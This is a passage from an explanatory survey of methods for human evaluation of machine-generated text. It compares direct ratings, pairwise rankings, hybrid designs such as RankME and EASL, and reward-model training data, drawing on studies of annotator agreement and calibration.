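Comparisons can measure acceptability too, if one of the two texts is known to be acceptable. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

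Comparing a system's work with a professional's is a good answer to the claim that only scores can show whether the system is usable. But somebody must first pay a professional to do every project, and the result depends on how good that professional was. The comparison also doesn't separate near misses from useless work. Fable 5 fell short on 84.2% of the projects, and a client would want to know how many of those needed ten minutes of correction and how many had to be redone.

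### Later systems and second opinions

Suppose a team has scored four systems on 200 prompts and a fifth appears a month later. The team can collect scores for the fifth system's 200 outputs and compare its average with the old ones. If the team had used pairwise comparisons instead, annotators would have to reread some of the old outputs to rank the new system against the others. Adding the new results to a Bradley-Terry model can also change the old systems' scores.

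The saving depends on the annotators' standards staying the same. If the new annotators are stricter, the fifth system will look worse than it is. For example, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 65% in October and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% in November. If it used the same tasks and graded them equally strictly, the update brought no improvement on this work; otherwise, the equal scores show very little. Researchers can guard against this problem by mixing some old outputs in with the new ones and checking that they receive roughly the same scores as before. This requires rereading far fewer old texts than a full repeat would.

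Scores on separate criteria are also easier to check. Output C, the vivid but false answer about autumn leaves, earned 1 point out of 8 on the rubric. A second person can check each lost point against a biology book and decide whether the first annotator was right. If the annotator recorded only a preference for A over C, the second person can agree or disagree but can't identify a specific mistake.

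Researchers can ask evaluators to compare texts on each criterion separately, roughly as Belz and Kow did for clarity and fluency. But an evaluator could correctly judge text A more accurate than text C even if both contained false statements. When a text must meet a criterion, such as a medical summary containing no invented dosage, evaluators need to judge that text on its own.

### How the translation contest changed its method

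The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems. For years its annotators ranked five translations of the same sentence at a time. In 2016 the organisers also tried direct assessment, in which annotators score each translation on its own, and in 2017 they made it the official method.

In direct assessment, annotators rate each text on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. In the version that WMT adopted, they compared each machine translation with a human one and judged how well it expressed the same meaning. They therefore needed to know only the language of the translation, which made it easier to recruit crowd workers.

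The trial suggested that the change was fairly safe, because the scores put the systems in almost the same order as the rankings had. Agreement between annotators on the rankings had been poor, so there was little reason to keep the old method. The scores also estimated how good the translations were, which the rankings couldn't do. In principle, researchers could use scores to check whether translation had improved over several years. Rankings can't show this, because a system can come first every year without getting any better.

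A single number doesn't show what was wrong with a translation, and a crowd worker may miss errors that a professional would notice. In 2024 the contest used professional annotators and a new method, Error Span Annotation (Zouhar, 2024). The annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error, labels the error as minor or major, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. A second reader can check the marks, and the annotator has to look for faults before choosing a score.

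WMT kept this method in 2025 for all but two language pairs (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For those two it used Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which annotators also sort each error into a category, such as accuracy. The extra detail helps developers know what to fix.

The 2026 contest brought back the side-by-side view. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced in March that people would judge all the systems, with none removed beforehand by automatic metrics, and that a new contrastive method was in preparation. WMT (2026) described this as one of the year's largest changes. A contrastive display shows the annotator several systems' translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar and Kocmi expect this to make judgements faster and more accurate.

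Each translation still gets its own error marks and score, so the change didn't restore the old rankings. WMT planned to use the scores to test automatic metrics both on short passages and on whole collections of text. The organisers also planned to show weaker systems less and less often as results came in. This directs more of the annotators' time to the systems competing for first place, but makes the scores for the rest less precise.

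WMT's organisers dropped a method that recorded only order and haven't gone back to it. But they also changed who gives the scores, what annotators must do before scoring, and whether annotators see other translations at the same time, so a scale from 0 to 100 evidently wasn't sufficient on its own. WMT's history therefore supports a narrower claim than that scoring is better than ranking.

### What badly calibrated scores still reveal

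The most serious objection to scores is that one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that, contrary to what many researchers conclude, scores contain usable information beyond the order in which each annotator placed the texts, even without assumptions about how annotators differ.

The simplest case has two texts and two annotators. Each annotator scores a different text, assigned at random. Each text has a true value x, and annotator j reports the score f_j(x). The function f_j can be any strictly increasing function, so an annotator may shift, squeeze or stretch the scale but always gives a better text a higher score. The researcher doesn't know the functions, and an opponent who wants the method to fail may even choose them.

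Neither annotator has seen both texts, so neither can rank them. A researcher who relies on rankings can only guess which is better, and will be right 50% of the time.

Choosing the text with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing when a different annotator scores each text. If one annotator always gives scores between 0 and 1 and the other always gives scores between 1 and 2, the text scored by the more generous annotator gets the higher score regardless of quality. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same data, is certain to beat guessing. Any rule that sometimes picks the lower-scored text fails when both annotators use the scale identically, because the higher-scored text is then the better one.

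Their solution is to trust the higher score with a probability that depends on the gap between the scores. If the gap is d, the researcher picks the text with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d)) / 2

and otherwise picks the other text. Here w is any function that rises with d and stays between 0 and 1. One choice is w(d) = d/(1 + d). With this choice, two equal scores lead to a coin toss, and a larger gap makes the researcher more likely to follow the scores.

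Suppose the better of two texts is worth 0.9 and the worse one 0.1. For a text worth x, a generous annotator reports 0.6 + 0.4x and a strict one reports 0.4x, so the generous annotator's lowest score, 0.6, is above the strict one's highest, 0.4. Each annotator scores one text, and either annotator is equally likely to get the better one.

| Who scores the better text | Its score | Score of the worse text | Gap | Chance of picking the higher score | Chance of being right |
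|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous annotator | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Strict annotator | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 60.9% | 39.1% |

The average chance of being right is 56.5%. Always choosing the higher score would be right in the first row and wrong in the second, for an average of 50%.

The method works because the gap between the two scores is informative even when their order isn't. Generosity and quality both widen the gap when the generous annotator has the better text, but they work against each other when the strict annotator has it, so the gap is smaller. The researcher therefore trusts the higher score more often when it belongs to the better text than when it doesn't.

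The same reasoning covers all rising functions. Call the better text's value x₁ and the worse one's x₂. Both annotators would give the better text the higher score, so

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₁) > f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₂)

and, after moving one term to each side,

f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) > f₁(x₂) − f₂(x₁).

The left side is annotator 1's score minus annotator 2's when annotator 1 has the better text, and the right side is the same difference when annotator 1 has the worse one. In the example, these differences are 0.92 and 0.28. The researcher is more likely to choose annotator 1's text when the difference is larger, and so chooses it more often when it is the better one.

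The method is guaranteed only to do better than 50%, and the improvement may be tiny. If the two texts are worth 0.55 and 0.45, the same annotators and the same w give 50.8%. The answer is also partly random, so two researchers with identical data may reach opposite conclusions.

The rule becomes more reliable with more annotators. Wang and Shah divide them into pairs, have each member of a pair score a different text, apply the rule to every pair and take a majority vote. If every pair were like the one in the table, about 100 pairs would give the right answer roughly nine times in ten. Comparing average scores doesn't carry the same guarantee, however many people take part. If one annotator adds a bonus larger than everyone else's differences combined, the text that person scores will have the higher mean.

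Scores can also add useful information to rankings. Suppose each annotator scores two texts from a longer list. The order of each pair rules out some overall rankings but usually leaves several possible. Wang and Shah start from one of these, look for neighbouring texts that could still swap places, and use the scores to decide whether to swap them. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method recovers the full order more often than any method that uses only the rankings. In their simulations, the advantage shrank as the list grew, because the method only swaps neighbours.

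When annotators are well calibrated, a rule that protects against arbitrary miscalibration is less accurate than using their scores directly. In another simulation, Wang and Shah drew the values of two texts at random between 0 and 1. When one annotator added a full point to every score, their rule was right about 55% of the time. When both annotators reported the true values, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right. A researcher who has good reason to trust the annotators should therefore use the scores directly.

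The theorem's only assumption about annotators is that their scores agree with their own order of preference. Wang and Shah warn that this may fail in short crowdsourced tasks, where workers spend little time on each answer and often find ranking easier and faster. They had in mind peer review of scientific papers and laboratory studies, where people take time over each judgement. Shah's earlier experiment with circles and piano notes supports the warning. Scores may well contain more information than a ranking when a doctor spends ten minutes on each summary, but the theorem may not apply to a worker who spends ten seconds.

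## The case for combining scores and comparisons

Researchers can combine comparison and scoring by showing annotators outputs side by side and asking them to score each one, as in WMT's new contrastive display. Supporters of such designs hope to get the steadier judgements of a comparison while still measuring how much the texts differ in quality.

| Design | What the annotator sees | What the number describes |
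|---|---|---|
| RankME | A reference text and several outputs | How good each output is in proportion to the reference |
| EASL | Five outputs | Each output's place between 0 and 100 |
| Preference strength | Two outputs | The size of the gap between them |
| System-level probabilistic assessment | Several outputs from each system | The chance that one system is better |

### Scoring against a reference

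In magnitude estimation, the annotator gets a reference text with a fixed value, such as 100, and scores other texts in proportion. A text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had annotators rank all the competing outputs against one another as they scored them. If a biology teacher's explanation of autumn leaves were the reference, an annotator might give 110 to Output A, 95 to B, 40 to D and 20 to C.

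The researchers tested three systems that turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 outputs per system for naturalness, overall quality and informativeness (whether the text includes all the useful facts). The workers used a 6-point rating, magnitude estimation of one output at a time, or RankME. The table shows the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than between annotators.

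| Quality judged | 6-point rating | One output against a reference | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The middle column shows how much of the improvement comes from the open-ended scale and the reference, before annotators see any competing outputs. The scale and reference account for most of the improvement in overall quality, but for naturalness, seeing the competing outputs helps just as much.

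These figures come from workers who judged one quality per task. When workers judged all three together, agreement on overall quality was only 0.02 with ratings and 0.10 with RankME, while agreement on informativeness was higher with ratings (0.93) than with RankME (0.72). Asking about one quality at a time therefore improved agreement on overall quality more than changing the method did.

RankME was the only method that put the three systems in a clear order for overall quality. Novikova and colleagues then reduced its scores to wins, losses and ties and ranked the systems again with TrueSkill, an algorithm that changes its estimates more when a result is more surprising. The rankings for all three qualities did not change, so the sizes of the scores had added nothing to them.

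Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, used RankME in a public contest with 20 systems and a baseline. Workers saw five randomly chosen outputs for the same facts, and TrueSkill again produced the final ranking from the order alone. According to *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), workers judged 4,239 such sets for naturalness. Each set contains ten pairs, so there were about 200 comparisons for each pairing of the 21 systems. Even so, 13 systems ended up in one group with no clear difference between them.

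### Anchoring on the reference

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. If every annotator is shown the number 100 and stays near it, their agreement will rise although their judgement hasn't improved. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested this on chatbots in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*. Four groups of 40 crowd workers judged the readability and coherence of three models' replies to 50 Reddit conversations.

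One group rated the replies on a 6-point scale, and another ranked them from best to worst. The other two groups scored them against a human reply. That reply was always worth 100 for one of these groups, while for the other its value was set by automatic formulas for readability and coherence, so it varied between conversations.

| Method | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between the two qualities |
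|---|---|---|---|
| 6-point rating | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Reference set by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Agreement was highest with the fixed reference, and most of that advantage disappeared when the reference value varied. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would bad reference values. The formulas' scores for the chatbots' replies had slightly negative correlations with human judgments, so the formulas may well have given the human replies misleading values too.

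The last column is more worrying. A chatbot's reply can be readable and have nothing to do with the conversation, yet annotators with a reference gave very similar scores for readability and for relevance to the conversation. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value pulled both scores towards it. They couldn't confirm this because they had no group that used an open-ended scale without a reference.

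Their agreement figures are also not comparable with those for RankME. Theirs seem to describe the average of a whole group, because when the researchers split each group into faster and slower workers, both parts had lower agreement than the whole.

A single reference is also theoretically weak because it fixes only one point on the scale. Two annotators can agree that the reference is worth 100 and still disagree about whether a brilliant answer deserves 120 or 300. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a proof from economics to show that averaging scores across people requires everyone to agree on the best and worst possible texts and give each the same value. A researcher can supply a perfect translation and a useless one, but can't do the same for stories because there is no single best story.

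### Choosing which texts to show together

The contest's workers saw five outputs chosen at random, but some combinations are more informative than others. Comparing an excellent text with a terrible one, for example, provides little information. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, therefore use a program to choose the items. In their method, EASL, an annotator sees five items and rates each on a slider from 0 to 100.

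The program represents each item by a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1. When an annotator gives a score s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the program adds s to α and 1 − s to β. Its estimate of the item's value is the peak of the curve:

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

Suppose three annotators give an item 80, 70 and 90. Then α is 3.4, β is 1.6 and the peak is 2.4/3, or 0.8. With these starting values, the peak is always the average of the scores, so any gain over ordinary sliders has to come from what the annotators see.

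After each round, the program picks the items with the widest curves, whose estimates are the least certain. It then draws four companions for each, favouring items with similar estimates. In the example, a companion with the same estimate would be nearly four times as likely to be drawn as one 50 points lower that has also had three scores.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared EASL with sliders that showed one item at a time. In one test, crowd workers judged how common 150 English verbs are, which can be checked by counting the verbs in a large collection of texts. Two rounds of EASL were about as accurate as three ordinary scores per verb. In another test, workers placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative to very liberal, and four rounds of EASL matched six ordinary scores per statement. The same number of judgements would therefore cover about 50% more items. EASL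 also needed fewer judgements to reproduce the official ranking of ten translation systems. The researchers paid workers the same per item in both methods, so these savings are in the number of judgements, not in time.

A third method used the same kind of screens but kept only the order of the items. It ranked them efficiently but squeezed them towards the middle, because order alone doesn't fix the ends of the scale. For example, the annotators who first labelled the collection put the statement "democrats are corrupt" at 0, the conservative end. EASL and ordinary sliders both put it at about 7, while the method based on order put it at 30. This test somewhat favoured the sliders, because the first labels were also averaged ratings, but it shows that scores help place items near the ends of the scale.

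Seeing texts together can also help with more detailed judgements. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared three tasks: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and only choosing the better of two. Annotators agreed more in both side-by-side tasks, and they marked errors more consistently when they could see a second translation. Those who only chose between translations declared more ties and so missed some small differences.

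### Which is better, and by how much

Annotators can also give a single number for the gap between two outputs, as they did with Belz and Kow's slider. In the earlier example, system X beats Y by 0.2 points on most prompts but loses by 3 when it fails. If X fails on 10% of the prompts and annotators state every gap exactly, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 3, or −0.12, so Y correctly comes out ahead.

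Most studies offer raters only a few steps, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better". If these count as 1, 2 and 3 points, X gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or +0.6, and wins even though it is the worse system. This happens because "much better" counts for only three times as much as "slightly better", when the real difference in quality is 15 times as large.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with the other. They use dollar amounts instead of words because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation so that someone who names large sums doesn't dominate the results.

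Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements. One of the high values, 6.34 after this adjustment, was for a question about data structures, where one answer was a proper list and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One of the low values, 0.13, was for two accurate answers about the nuclear family, one of them more formal. Annotators would choose the list over the spreadsheet error nearly every time, and they would choose the better answer just as often if the only difference were an obvious spelling mistake. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the spreadsheet error and the spelling mistake alike.

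Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model people would prefer overall. The proof generalises the problem with system X. When they trained one program on the amounts and another on the choices alone, the first predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error, though the comparison favours it because it had been trained on the same kind of number. They also report that language models trained with the amounts scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

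### Asking for a verdict on the whole system

In all these designs, annotators judge individual texts and the researcher decides how to combine the results. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that no way of combining them is correct for everyone, just as the novelist might prefer system X and the hospital system Y. Their method, system-level probabilistic assessment, therefore leaves that decision to the annotator.

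Each annotator reads outputs from both systems for the same few prompts and then states, from 0 to 100, the chance that system X is the better writer. The researcher can also ask for the chance that the other system is better and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. The researcher then averages the remaining answers and tests whether the average differs significantly from 50%.

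In the main experiment, 90 crowd workers read stories for five prompts. For each prompt, a person had written one story, and four sizes of the language model GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest) had written one each. The workers didn't know which stories a person had written. They gave probabilities for pairs of systems and also rated the stories from 1 to 5.

| X and Y | Expected result | Average stated chance that X is better | X's mean rating minus Y's |
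|---|---|---|---|
| babbage and ada | X better | 69% | +0.64 |
| curie and babbage | X better | 63% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | X better | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| ada and human | Y better | 42% | −0.82 |
| human and davinci | No difference | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The probabilities matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the ratings distort people's preferences, which is consistent with their proof that averaging ratings can reverse a preference.

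The score of five to two overstates the difference. Nobody knew the true order of the writers. The researchers assumed that larger models write better stories, and they relied on an earlier study in which people couldn't tell davinci's text from human text. Mean ratings also rose with each step in size across the four models, as expected, but two of the steps weren't statistically significant. For ada and the human writer, ratings gave a clearer result than the probabilities, with significance at the 1% level rather than the 10% level.

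The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with one another. Workers were 69% confident that babbage was better than ada but only 58% confident that the human was better than ada, even though they judged the human to be at least as good as davinci. Stated confidence doesn't have to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but this result suggests that it is an imperfect measure of quality.

The results depend on how many examples each person reads. In a similar test with computer-generated images, people generally became more certain as they saw more images per system, but those who saw only one were surprisingly confident. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend at least four examples. Each person gives only one opinion per pair of systems, so a study needs many annotators. Someone may also be 95% sure that a system is only very slightly better, so high certainty doesn't mean the system is worth switching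 to.

### Training data with both kinds of judgement

Developers who train language models on human judgements often start with a reward model, a program trained to score outputs as people would. They then train the language model to write outputs that score highly. Some reward models are trained to predict ratings, and others use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two outputs people would choose. Until recently it was hard to compare the two approaches fairly, because no public dataset had both ratings and preferences for the same texts.

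In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a dataset with both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. For each prompt, annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. At least three people judged most pairs.

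When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences contained distinctions that the five-point scale had lost. Overall, though, the strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings. Some of that correlation probably comes from annotators wanting to be consistent, since they had just rated both responses when they compared them.

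Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses.

| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

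The figure for preferences with strength comes from counting a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. Requiring a larger gap between the scores of "much better" pairs, instead of weighting them more heavily, gave no improvement. With about 3,000 tasks, chance can easily move a score by half a point. The results therefore show that ratings and preferences with strength are about equally useful, but only suggest that combining the two helps.

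The reward model trained on ratings gave scores between about 0 and 4 that kept the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer could discard every response below 3. Scores from the best Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and did not support such a cut-off.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer relevant, because the best models score above 95% and formatting reveals the answer in some tasks. This later dataset from the same company, Nvidia, has 40,476 pairs and uses the same scale of preference strength. The researchers trained their reward models on these preferences without ratings.

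The new data also show that a shared scale causes trouble even when people only compare texts. One contractor's annotators mostly rated one response "better" than the other, while another contractor's annotators, who judged texts in languages other than English, stayed closer to the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its staff to give stronger verdicts, or that the second group's prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. Anyone who pools the two sets has to guess which explanation is right.

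Two datasets use scores and comparisons for different purposes. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer alone on requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side for overall preference. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which covers AI agents that handle personal information, annotators choose which of two responses they prefer and also answer yes or no on whether each one leaks sensitive information and whether it omits something the task needs. If both responses leak a patient's diagnosis, a model trained on the preference alone would learn to imitate the preferred response even though it leaks.

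## Do people agree more when they compare?

Supporters of comparison expect it to make annotators more consistent, and many researchers treat this as settled. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing software built on language models, repeats the claim with a citation but doesn't test it. Translation researchers acted on the same belief twenty years ago. According to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), the first large evaluation campaigns used five-point scales, but annotators struggled to tell a translation that kept "most meaning" from one that kept "much meaning". The organisers soon switched to rankings, and a 2007 analysis found that annotators then agreed more with each other and were more consistent in their own judgments. But rankings don't show how much better one translation is than another, and the campaigns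 later returned to scores.

A fair test has people both rate and compare the same texts. Five studies did this between 2010 and 2021 and reached different conclusions. A few newer ones help explain why.

### Clarity and fluency gave different answers

In 2010 Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments. The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, the short phrases about pictures mentioned earlier, and introductions to Wikipedia articles in which a program had chosen how to refer to each person. One group of evaluators rated the texts one at a time, and another moved a slider to show which of two texts they preferred and how strongly.

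They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly several people rank the same items. Add up the ranks each item receives, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For m people and n items,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Suppose two annotators rank three systems in the order P, Q, R and a third ranks them P, R, Q. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, so S is 14 and W is 0.78. If all three rankings were identical, W would be 1.

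Their other main statistic, the F ratio, is the variation between systems divided by the variation among scores for the same system. F is close to 1 if the systems don't differ, and it rises as the choice of system explains more of the variation in the scores.

The Wikipedia experiment is the cleanest of the three, because each version had ten students from the same pool and 300 trials, each a single screen showing either one text or one pair.

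| Wikipedia texts | Clarity, ratings | Clarity, preferences | Fluency, ratings | Fluency, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F ratio for system | 11.0 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 26.6 |
| Significant differences, out of 45 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 24 |
| W between evaluators | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| W for one evaluator's repeated judgements | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Preferences improved every figure for clarity and worsened every figure for fluency, although the two agreement figures for fluency barely changed. Belz and Kow suggest that the design was partly to blame, because evaluators compared each system's text only with the original human-written article, never with another system's text. Another likely reason is that the students already agreed well when they rated fluency, which left little room for improvement. With ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that the systems differed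 less in clarity than in fluency. The preference results suggest instead that the students found clarity harder to rate.

In the weather experiment, evaluators compared every system with every other. Ratings of clarity separated 24 of the 55 pairs of systems, while preferences separated 34. But there were 484 ratings and 1,210 comparisons, and if the systems really differ, the part of F above 1 rises roughly in proportion to the number of judgements. The ratings gave an F of 23.5, so 2.5 times as many would have given about 57, more than the 45.1 from preferences. The extra data could therefore account for the whole gain. The evaluators also differed, since university staff did the rating and linguistics students did the comparing.

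The larger number of trials doesn't fully explain the gain in clarity for the phrases about pictures. F rose from 6.4 with ratings to 46.5 with comparisons, which had 3.5 times as many trials. The extra trials alone would have raised F to about 20. Even if people had rated as many texts as they read in the comparisons, F would have reached only about 39.

Agreement on clarity was higher with preferences in all three experiments, but agreement on fluency hardly changed. For the phrases about pictures, the average rank correlation between two judges on fluency was 0.63 for ratings and 0.64 for preferences. W was slightly lower with preferences, at 0.65 against 0.68, but W tends to be higher when there are fewer judges, and 8 people rated while 28 compared. The average correlation, (mW − 1)/(m − 1) for m judges, corrects for this.

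### Ranking summaries that have nothing wrong with them

Steen and Markert used sixty crowd workers for each method and quality, so differences in the amount of data can't explain their results. Workers in the ranking group ordered five summaries of the same news article, without ties.

| Quality | Method | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating, 1 to 7 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
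| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetitiveness | Rating, 1 to 7 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetitiveness | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking nearly doubled alpha for coherence but lowered it for repetitiveness. This is because coherence scores were spread over the scale, while most repetitiveness scores were 7, meaning that the summary didn't repeat itself at all. Workers complained that such summaries were difficult to rank.

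Suppose four of an article's five summaries contain no repetition and the fifth repeats a sentence. Two careful annotators could both rate them 7, 7, 7, 7 and 3. If they have to rank the summaries without ties, both will put the repetitive one last but order the other four at random. They will produce the same ranking only once in 24 attempts on average, and the correlation between their rankings will average 0.5. If all five summaries are free of repetition, the correlation will average zero. All of this disagreement comes from having to rank summaries that both annotators consider equal.

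### Small differences in accuracy

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used this design to study whether summaries agree with their source articles. They compared a 5-point rating with best-worst scaling, using four summarisation systems and 100 articles from each of two collections. CNN/DM pairs news articles with summaries of about three sentences, and XSum pairs articles with one-sentence summaries that compress the text more and tend to contain more errors.

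| Collection | Method | Alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DM | Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| XSum | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum | Best-worst scaling | 0.25 | 0.90 |

On XSum, rating and ranking were about equally reliable. On CNN/DM, the ratings were barely reliable, because two halves of the same study put the systems in quite different orders.

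The systems' average ratings explain most of this. On XSum they ran from 2.79 to 3.43, and on CNN/DM only from 3.86 to 4.02. Let V be the variance of the systems' averages and E the variance of the error in each average within one half of the study. The expected correlation between the halves is

V / (V + E)

Each half has about 150 ratings per system. If single ratings typically fall one point from their system's average, E is 1/150, or 0.0067. V is 0.084 on XSum and 0.0055 on CNN/DM, so the formula gives 0.93 and 0.45, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues measured. The one-point figure is an assumption, and such a rough calculation wouldn't normally match this closely. Still, the annotators needn't have been more careless on CNN/DM to produce the lower figure, because the systems' average ratings there were so close that ordinary errors were as large as the differences between them.

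Best-worst scaling worked better with these small gaps. Tang and colleagues think this is because it forced annotators to choose between summaries they would otherwise have given the same high score. Reliability improved further, to 0.92 on CNN/DM, when annotators also rated on a 3-point scale how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

They also report that annotators gave different labels to 75% of the CNN/DM summaries with best-worst scaling, against 88% with ratings. This comparison favors best-worst scaling because that method has only three outcomes for each summary (best, worst or unmarked). Three annotators choosing at random would disagree on 84% of summaries with best-worst scaling and on 96% with a 5-point scale.

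### Ratings with the generosity taken out

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found that people agreed about as much when rating translations as when comparing them. They used 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the pairs.

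The researchers then standardised the ratings by subtracting each annotator's average from their scores and dividing by the standard deviation. After this, someone who gives mostly 4s and 5s can show the same pattern as someone who gives mostly 2s and 3s. This raised alpha for the ratings to 0.28. Researchers can't standardise choices in this way, because a choice doesn't show how high or low an annotator tends to score.

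The students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves when they saw the same items again than the students who rated them, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40, but the difference was not significant with so few people. The students who compared also found their task slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. They had most difficulty choosing between two translations that were similar or similarly bad.

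Dropping the least consistent annotators raised agreement more for ratings than for comparisons. The eight most consistent raters reached an alpha of 0.51, while the five most consistent comparers reached 0.39. Dropping the translations that caused the most disagreement raised agreement more for comparisons, to an alpha of 0.35, against 0.32 for ratings. Disagreement therefore came more from particular people when annotators rated translations, and more from particular texts when they compared them.

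Kreutzer and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise comparisons, then checked both against a measure of how many edits would turn a translation into a human one. The correlation with this measure was 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the pairwise model (the published figures are negative because fewer edits mean a better translation). The gap was just as large when the researchers replaced the students' judgements with scores from a formula, so human error can't be the main cause. Both correlations are low, and the much larger Nvidia dataset described earlier showed little difference between the two kinds of judgement.

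The choice of statistic can hide agreement in people's ratings. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), five annotators rated explanations of 30 claims on four qualities. Alpha was between 0.10 and 0.36, which suggests little agreement, while W was between 0.64 and 0.79. Alpha falls when one annotator is stricter than another, but W depends only on how each annotator orders the competing methods. A study that reports alpha for its ratings and W for its comparisons would therefore be biased towards finding more agreement in the comparisons.

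*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* avoided this problem by reducing each annotator's judgement of a pair of translations to "better", "worse" or "equal", whichever method had produced it, before calculating alpha. The same three professional translators judged each translation with all three methods. The researchers chose systems of similar quality because most studies need to detect small differences.

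| Method | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Only choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Agreement hardly rose when people just chose the better translation. It rose substantially when translators saw both texts and marked every error, but in only one of the two language pairs. The researchers suggest that people who only choose have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and that each person does so differently.

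### What predicts the better method

Steen and Markert advise that ratings may be better when many summaries are similar, whereas Tang and colleagues recommend best-worst scaling for similar summaries. Both studies took their articles from the CNN/DM collection, so their advice seems impossible to reconcile.

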